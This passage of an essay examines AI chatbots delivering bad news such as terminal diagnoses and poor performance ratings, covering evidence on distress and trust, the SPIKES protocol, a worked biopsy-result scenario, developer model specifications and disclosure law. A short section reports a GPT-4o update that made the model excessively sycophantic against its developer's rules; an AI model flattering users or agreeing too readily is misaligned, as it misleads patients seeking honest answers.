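The worst problem was that Quintana was hard of hearing in his right ear and the robot couldn't get to the other side of the bed, so Wilharm had to repeat the news to him herself, without any warning. A doctor in the room could have walked round the bed, but an AI on the same robot couldn't have, and it might not have detected that the patient couldn't hear.

The hospital said it regretted falling short of the family's expectations, but added that the visit followed earlier ones by physicians and was not used to deliver the initial diagnosis. Steve Pantilat, a palliative care physician in San Francisco who had no part in the case, told reporters that video meetings can be warm and that not every conversation in person shows compassion. The telephone studies that Mueller and colleagues pooled support his view to some extent, since patients who expected a well-prepared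 call were about as anxious afterwards as those who got the news in person. Most of what went wrong in Fremont could have been avoided while still using video. The daughter's objection would partly remain, because she accepted the technology for casual medical information but thought it had no place with patients who are about to die.

### Whether a machine causes more distress

The claim that a machine makes bad news more distressing has the least support of the four. People who heard a simulated diagnosis from a supposed AI reported less stress than those who heard it from a doctor. In the eSMARTER trial, people who learned a real genetic risk online were not appreciably more anxious than those who learned it from a clinician.

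Neither study involved anyone who learned he was dying, so they can't rule out that a machine would be worse for someone like Quintana. After a poor performance rating, employees felt less shame but were less confident when the criticism came from an AI rather than a human. The claim that machines make bad news worse therefore seems right about some reactions to a poor rating and wrong about others. Distress alone doesn't justify a ban on machines delivering bad news of every kind.

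### Whether bad news calls for someone who can care

The third claim might mean that patients feel better if the messenger cares. Studies of comfort only partly support this, because many people feel understood by an AI even when they know it is one.

Perhaps a patient is owed another person's acknowledgement when she receives bad news, regardless of how she feels. Suppose two women learn that they have six months to live, one from a doctor who sits with her and the other from an automated letter, and both are equally calm that evening. Many people would still think the second woman had been badly treated. On this view, a terminal diagnosis is an event in someone's life that another person ought to recognise, much as friends ought to come to a funeral even if the widow would cope without them.

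One objection is that doctors don't always care. A tired doctor who reads out a result on the way to another patient gives less recognition than the argument assumes. Defenders can answer that the doctor was at least able to care, so the patient can legitimately complain if the doctor didn't. If a letter is cold, the patient can reasonably blame only the people who sent it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that it is uncertain whether Claude has some kind of consciousness. But the patient in the example needs a reason to believe that someone cares what happens to her, and a possibility that even the developer can't confirm is a poor reason.

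A stronger reply is that recognition is owed but doesn't have to come at the same moment as the news. A woman could read her result on a screen and talk to her doctor half an hour later. K12, the patient in Türkiye who had asked ChatGPT first, still found it different to hear the news from her physician, so the doctor's acknowledgement still mattered. If her reaction is typical, the argument supports a prompt conversation with a person after grave news more than it supports a rule about who gives the news first. It hardly applies to results such as slightly raised cholesterol, which don't call for sympathy.

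### Who answers for the result

When patients demand that someone answer for a result, they want someone to answer their questions and someone to be responsible if the result is wrong or is delivered badly. Some cancer patients in the studies that Hilbers and colleagues reviewed worried that an AI is not accountable for clinical decisions.

The person responsible for a diagnosis or assessment doesn't have to be the one who delivers it. A pathologist takes responsibility for a biopsy report without meeting the patient. A hospital could likewise name a clinician in every message its chatbot sends about a result, and include a phone number that the clinician's team answers. An employer could name the manager responsible for an automated rating.

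However, if a clinician signs 300 chatbot messages a day without reading them, the patient has someone to blame but nobody who knows her case. This may even make things worse, because the signature suggests that a person has checked the result. The fourth claim therefore supports having a reachable human with the time and authority to correct mistakes, and a system without one shouldn't deliver serious news.

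Together, these claims are a good reason to have a human deliver grave diagnoses by default, and to keep a human within easy reach in every case. They don't justify forbidding a machine to explain a result to someone who asks. How well the machine explains it depends on details that doctors have thought about for decades.

### Before the news

The best-known method for giving bad news is SPIKES, a six-step protocol that a group of North American cancer doctors published in 2000. The letters stand for setting, perception, invitation, knowledge, emotion, and strategy and summary. *How to Effectively Communicate Dismal Diagnoses in Dermatology and Venereology* describes the main idea of SPIKES as "Before you tell, ask". In *Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES*, McCollom and Tsang (2026) explain each step and suggest how doctors can adapt it to portals and video calls.

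SPIKES is well known, but the evidence that it helps patients is limited. *Understanding delivery of bad news in the emergency department*, a 2026 review, points out that evaluations of such protocols tend to measure clinicians' confidence and satisfaction more than what patients and families think. Most of the evidence also comes from settings where the doctor has a private room and time to prepare. SPIKES is best treated as a sensible checklist that nobody has validated for use by machines.

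Doctors giving bad news should find a quiet, private place, sit down, silence their devices and know who else is in the room. A chatbot can't tell whether a patient is at home or on a bus, but it can ask whether she is somewhere private and whether she would like someone with her. Because it has no other appointments, it can wait until the setting is right. To avoid revealing the news by accident, the hospital should have notifications on a locked phone show only that a message has arrived. Quintana's case suggests that the hospital should also consider whether the patient can see, hear and read what it sends through its chosen channel.

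In the perception step, the doctor asks an open question, such as what the patient thinks is wrong, to find out what she already understands. A chatbot can ask this too, and with her permission it can compare her answer with her records. But it can't see from a puzzled look that she has misunderstood, as a doctor can, and it can't easily tell misunderstanding from denial. In the Würzburg experiment, people wrote shorter and less useful accounts for a chatbot than for a doctor, so one open question probably won't be enough. The system should follow up with specific questions, such as what the clinic said the test was for and whether she has read anything about the result.

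**Invitation.** Next, the doctor asks how much the patient wants to know. Some patients want every detail, while others want the main point or would rather a relative heard it first. McCollom and Tsang warn that serious illness can change these preferences, and that avoiding information may be a way of coping.

A chatbot can easily ask patients how much they want to know, but the timing is difficult because the question can give away the result. Suppose that 10 of every 100 biopsies at a clinic find cancer, and that the system asks "How much would you like to know?" only before giving those 10 results. Patients will soon learn that the question means cancer. Also asking 9 of the other 90 patients, to disguise the pattern, doesn't help much. Of the 19 patients who then see the question, 10 have cancer, so seeing it raises a patient's chance of having cancer from 10% to about 53%.

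The clinic should therefore ask all patients how they want to receive the result when it orders the test, before it has a result to withhold. The options could include seeing the result immediately, waiting for a call, or having a chosen relative receive it. McCollom and Tsang advise doctors to help patients set their portal preferences and to suggest a portal designee to patients who get anxious about results. Users of the Dutch portal changed their chosen delays after some experience, so patients should be able to change their minds until they receive the result.

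### Giving the news

Doctors should warn the patient that difficult information is coming, then give it in small pieces and plain words, and check that she has understood. The warning can be a single sentence, such as "The result is more serious than we hoped." McCollom and Tsang think this may ease the emotional impact. They also caution against technical language and bluntness.

A chatbot is probably best at putting a diagnosis in plain words. It can turn "invasive ductal carcinoma" into "breast cancer that has grown beyond the milk duct where it started", in the patient's own language, and repeat it as often as she likes. The word "cancer" has to appear early, because a system that tries to be gentle may write "some unusual cells", which would leave her thinking she is healthy.

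The message should also make clear where each statement comes from. It should identify the system as an AI, name the human who made the diagnosis if there was one, and separate that person's findings from the chatbot's explanation. One focus group participant wanted this from the portal chatbot: "I want to know upfront if this is summarizing or interpreting my results." If the AI made the assessment, the patient needs to know how often it is wrong and whether a clinician has checked this result. An employee receiving a performance rating needs to know which data the software counted and over what period.

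People find the same sympathetic words less empathic when they are labeled as AI-written. But leaving off the label risks much greater harm, because a patient who thinks she is writing to a nurse and later finds out that she wasn't may stop believing the hospital about other things, including her treatment.

The chatbot group in the Huntington's experiment did worst on multiple-choice questions about what they had been told, so the system should check recall rather than assume that a person has absorbed what she read. A doctor might ask, "What will you tell your husband about this?" This sounds less like an exam than "Please repeat the three main points", and it shows what the patient has understood. The check only needs to cover the main finding and the next step. She can look up the rest if the system gives her a short written summary, with pictures or speech where they help.

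In the fifth step, which deals with emotion, the doctor names the patient's feelings, treats them as reasonable and gives her time. A chatbot has only her typed words to go on. If she stops typing, it can't tell whether she is crying or has just stepped away. It can't hold her hand, and it can't use silence as a doctor does, because a chat that goes unanswered feels broken rather than companionable.

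The system can keep its replies short and respond to what the person has written. Rubin and colleagues found that an AI label mainly weakens expressions of shared feeling or care, so "You said you're most worried about your children" is safer than "My heart aches for you", and it is also true. The system should also offer to connect her with a human at this point without waiting for her to ask, since people who would rather confide in a human may be too upset to look for the button.

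### What happens next

**Strategy and summary.** The last step is to give the patient a plan. She should leave with an appointment, a number to call and some idea of the aim of treatment, even if it can no longer cure her. A chatbot linked to the clinic's diary can book the appointment immediately and help her write down her questions. It can't decide on treatment and shouldn't guess what the decision will be. If the clinic can't offer an appointment within a reasonable time, it needs to solve that problem before it switches on the chatbot.

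After a rejection or a poor rating, the plan should include a way to appeal. People tend to see an unfavourable decision as fairer when an AI has made it, and may accept a mistaken one. The message should therefore give the reasons, the deadline for appealing and the name of a person who can change the decision, and let employees start an appeal with one click. They shouldn't have to prove an error first, because they usually can't see the data that would prove it.

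An employer can also learn from appeals. Suppose that a company's software gives 1,000 poor ratings, 20 people appeal and 10 of them win. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the company can't conclude that half of all the ratings are wrong. But some of the other 980 may be wrong too, so the company should have a human check a random sample of them. This would also protect employees who were too discouraged to complain.

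### A biopsy result on a Friday evening

To see how these choices fit together, suppose a woman had a biopsy of a breast lump on Tuesday. When the clinic booked it, she chose to see her result as soon as it was ready. On Friday at six, she gets a message on her phone saying that the clinic has news for her, but not what the news is.

The chat opens by stating plainly that she is dealing with an AI system that explains results for the breast clinic. It adds that a doctor on call has read her report and can ring her before eight. Every patient gets this message, whether the result is good or bad. She types that she would rather read the report now. The system asks whether she is somewhere private and what the clinic told her about the lump. She replies that she is in her kitchen, her husband is next door, and the nurse thought it was probably a cyst.

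"The result is more serious than that," the system replies. "Are you ready to hear it?" She says yes. "The biopsy found breast cancer. A pathologist diagnosed it by examining the tissue. The report doesn't show whether the cancer has spread, and you will need more tests to find out."

She writes, "Am I going to die?" The system could reply, "I can't tell from this report. Many people recover from breast cancer, but your chances depend on tests you haven't had yet. I can ask the doctor to ring you now, if you'd like." This would be better than giving in to the temptation to say she will be fine, or evading the question by telling her to ask her doctor. The woman agrees to the call. While she waits, the system asks what she plans to tell her husband. She types that she has cancer and that it has spread. The system immediately corrects her belief that the cancer has spread, and tells the doctor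 about the misunderstanding.

The chatbot may have added little if a doctor was available all along. It let the woman choose how to hear the result and caught a mistake that might have spoiled her night, but the doctor might have done both. The chatbot is more useful on the many Fridays when no doctor is free until Tuesday. It should not then pretend that a call is possible, which would be worse than offering none. It should tell her about the wait before she opens the result, so that she can decide whether to find out now and wait four days to talk to someone.

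### What developers ask of their models

Most patients who ask a machine about a result use a general chatbot, so its developer's rules matter more to them than any hospital's. Anthropic trains its models on a document called Claude's constitution. According to the company's summary, Claude should "speak frankly and from a place of genuine care" and treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. The constitution also advises on balancing honesty with compassion. Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and relies on the model's judgement, because it thinks rigid rules can work badly in unforeseen situations.

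OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives more specific rules, with examples of good and bad replies. It forbids even white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" counts as a violation. The model should instead acknowledge his feelings and admit that it can't predict her answer. OpenAI also tells its models not to sugar-coat things and to avoid unrealistic reassurance in mental health conversations. The reply to "Am I going to die?" in the example above would fit both companies' published aims.

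The companies differ more in how much they disclose about diagnosis. Anthropic's summary mentions separate guidelines on medical advice but doesn't give their content. OpenAI asks its models to inform users but not to give definitive advice that should come from a licensed professional. If a user gets dizzy when standing up, the model may explain that this typically comes from a drop in blood pressure called orthostatic hypotension, but it may not write "You have orthostatic hypotension." This rule applies when the model itself makes the assessment. When K17 uploaded her biopsy report, a pathologist had already made the diagnosis, so a chatbot's refusal to translate it would not have protected anyone.

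The invitation step of SPIKES tells doctors to hold back what a patient doesn't want to hear, while OpenAI counts it as a lie of omission to deliberately withhold facts that would materially change what the user believes. The two are compatible when the patient makes the choice, because users can override OpenAI's rule with an explicit instruction. Developers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, can override it too. A clinic could use this to keep back a result until a doctor has called, and an employer could use it to hide the real reason for a rejection. OpenAI notes that misleading people in this way may break its separate usage policies. Still, the model's default honesty protects a patient or employee only if the organisation that deploys it keeps the default.

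OpenAI tells its models not to pretend to be human or to have feelings, although a model may affirm that it cares about human well-being if someone asks about its principles. A frightened patient may find it hard to distinguish that affirmation from a claim to have feelings. OpenAI also wants its models to support people's ties to others, which should mean encouraging the woman in the kitchen to call her husband in.

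The rules described here come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list further updates, the latest in August 2026. That update clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits. Both changes matter when a patient misreads a harmless result and asks when her treatment starts.

Models also don't always follow the rules their developers publish. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always match the ideals in its constitution, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a statement of how the company wants models to behave. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, against the company's own rules. A sycophantic model is especially dangerous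 for a patient who writes that her lump is surely nothing and hopes the model will agree.

Direct tests of AI models delivering bad news would help, but much of the recent work uses AI to train clinicians to do it instead. *Breaking bad news with reflective AI virtual experience (BRAVE)*, from 2026, describes a simulation in which clinicians practise these conversations with generative AI. McCollom and Tsang cite similar projects with simulated patients for emergency doctors. In the review by Hilbers and colleagues, the study closest to a test of the machine itself asked 17 people with pancreatic cancer to rate answers from a chatbot and from specialists. They rated the chatbot's slightly higher for empathy, clarity and content. But delivering bad news involves more than answering questions, so a proper test would include a patient who doesn't want to know, one who misunderstands, and one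 who stops replying.

### What the law requires

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since 1 January 2025, is the most directly relevant disclosure law. When a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce a message about a patient's clinical information, the message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. In a continuous online chat, the disclaimer must stay visible throughout. The law does not cover messages about administrative matters, such as appointments.

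The law makes an exception if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message. This gives clinics a good reason to have someone check what the AI writes. But a patient may then get a sympathetic note about her cancer without learning that a machine drafted it, which is not what the focus group wanted. The law applies to healthcare providers, so it doesn't cover patients like K17 who take their own reports to a general chatbot. The European Union's AI Act has a wider rule, scheduled to apply from 2 August 2026, that requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

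Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where people have explicitly consented or a contract requires the decision, but even then they can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The regulation's preamble mentions online recruitment without human involvement as an example, so a job applicant rejected by software alone has a fairly strong claim.

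A patient's position is less clear, because a diagnosis is a finding about her body and may not count as a "decision" until someone uses it to grant or refuse her something, such as a treatment or an insurance payment. The word "solely" is also open to interpretation. A manager who approves every rating the software proposes has taken part in the process, but if he never looks at the evidence, the employee has had no real human review.
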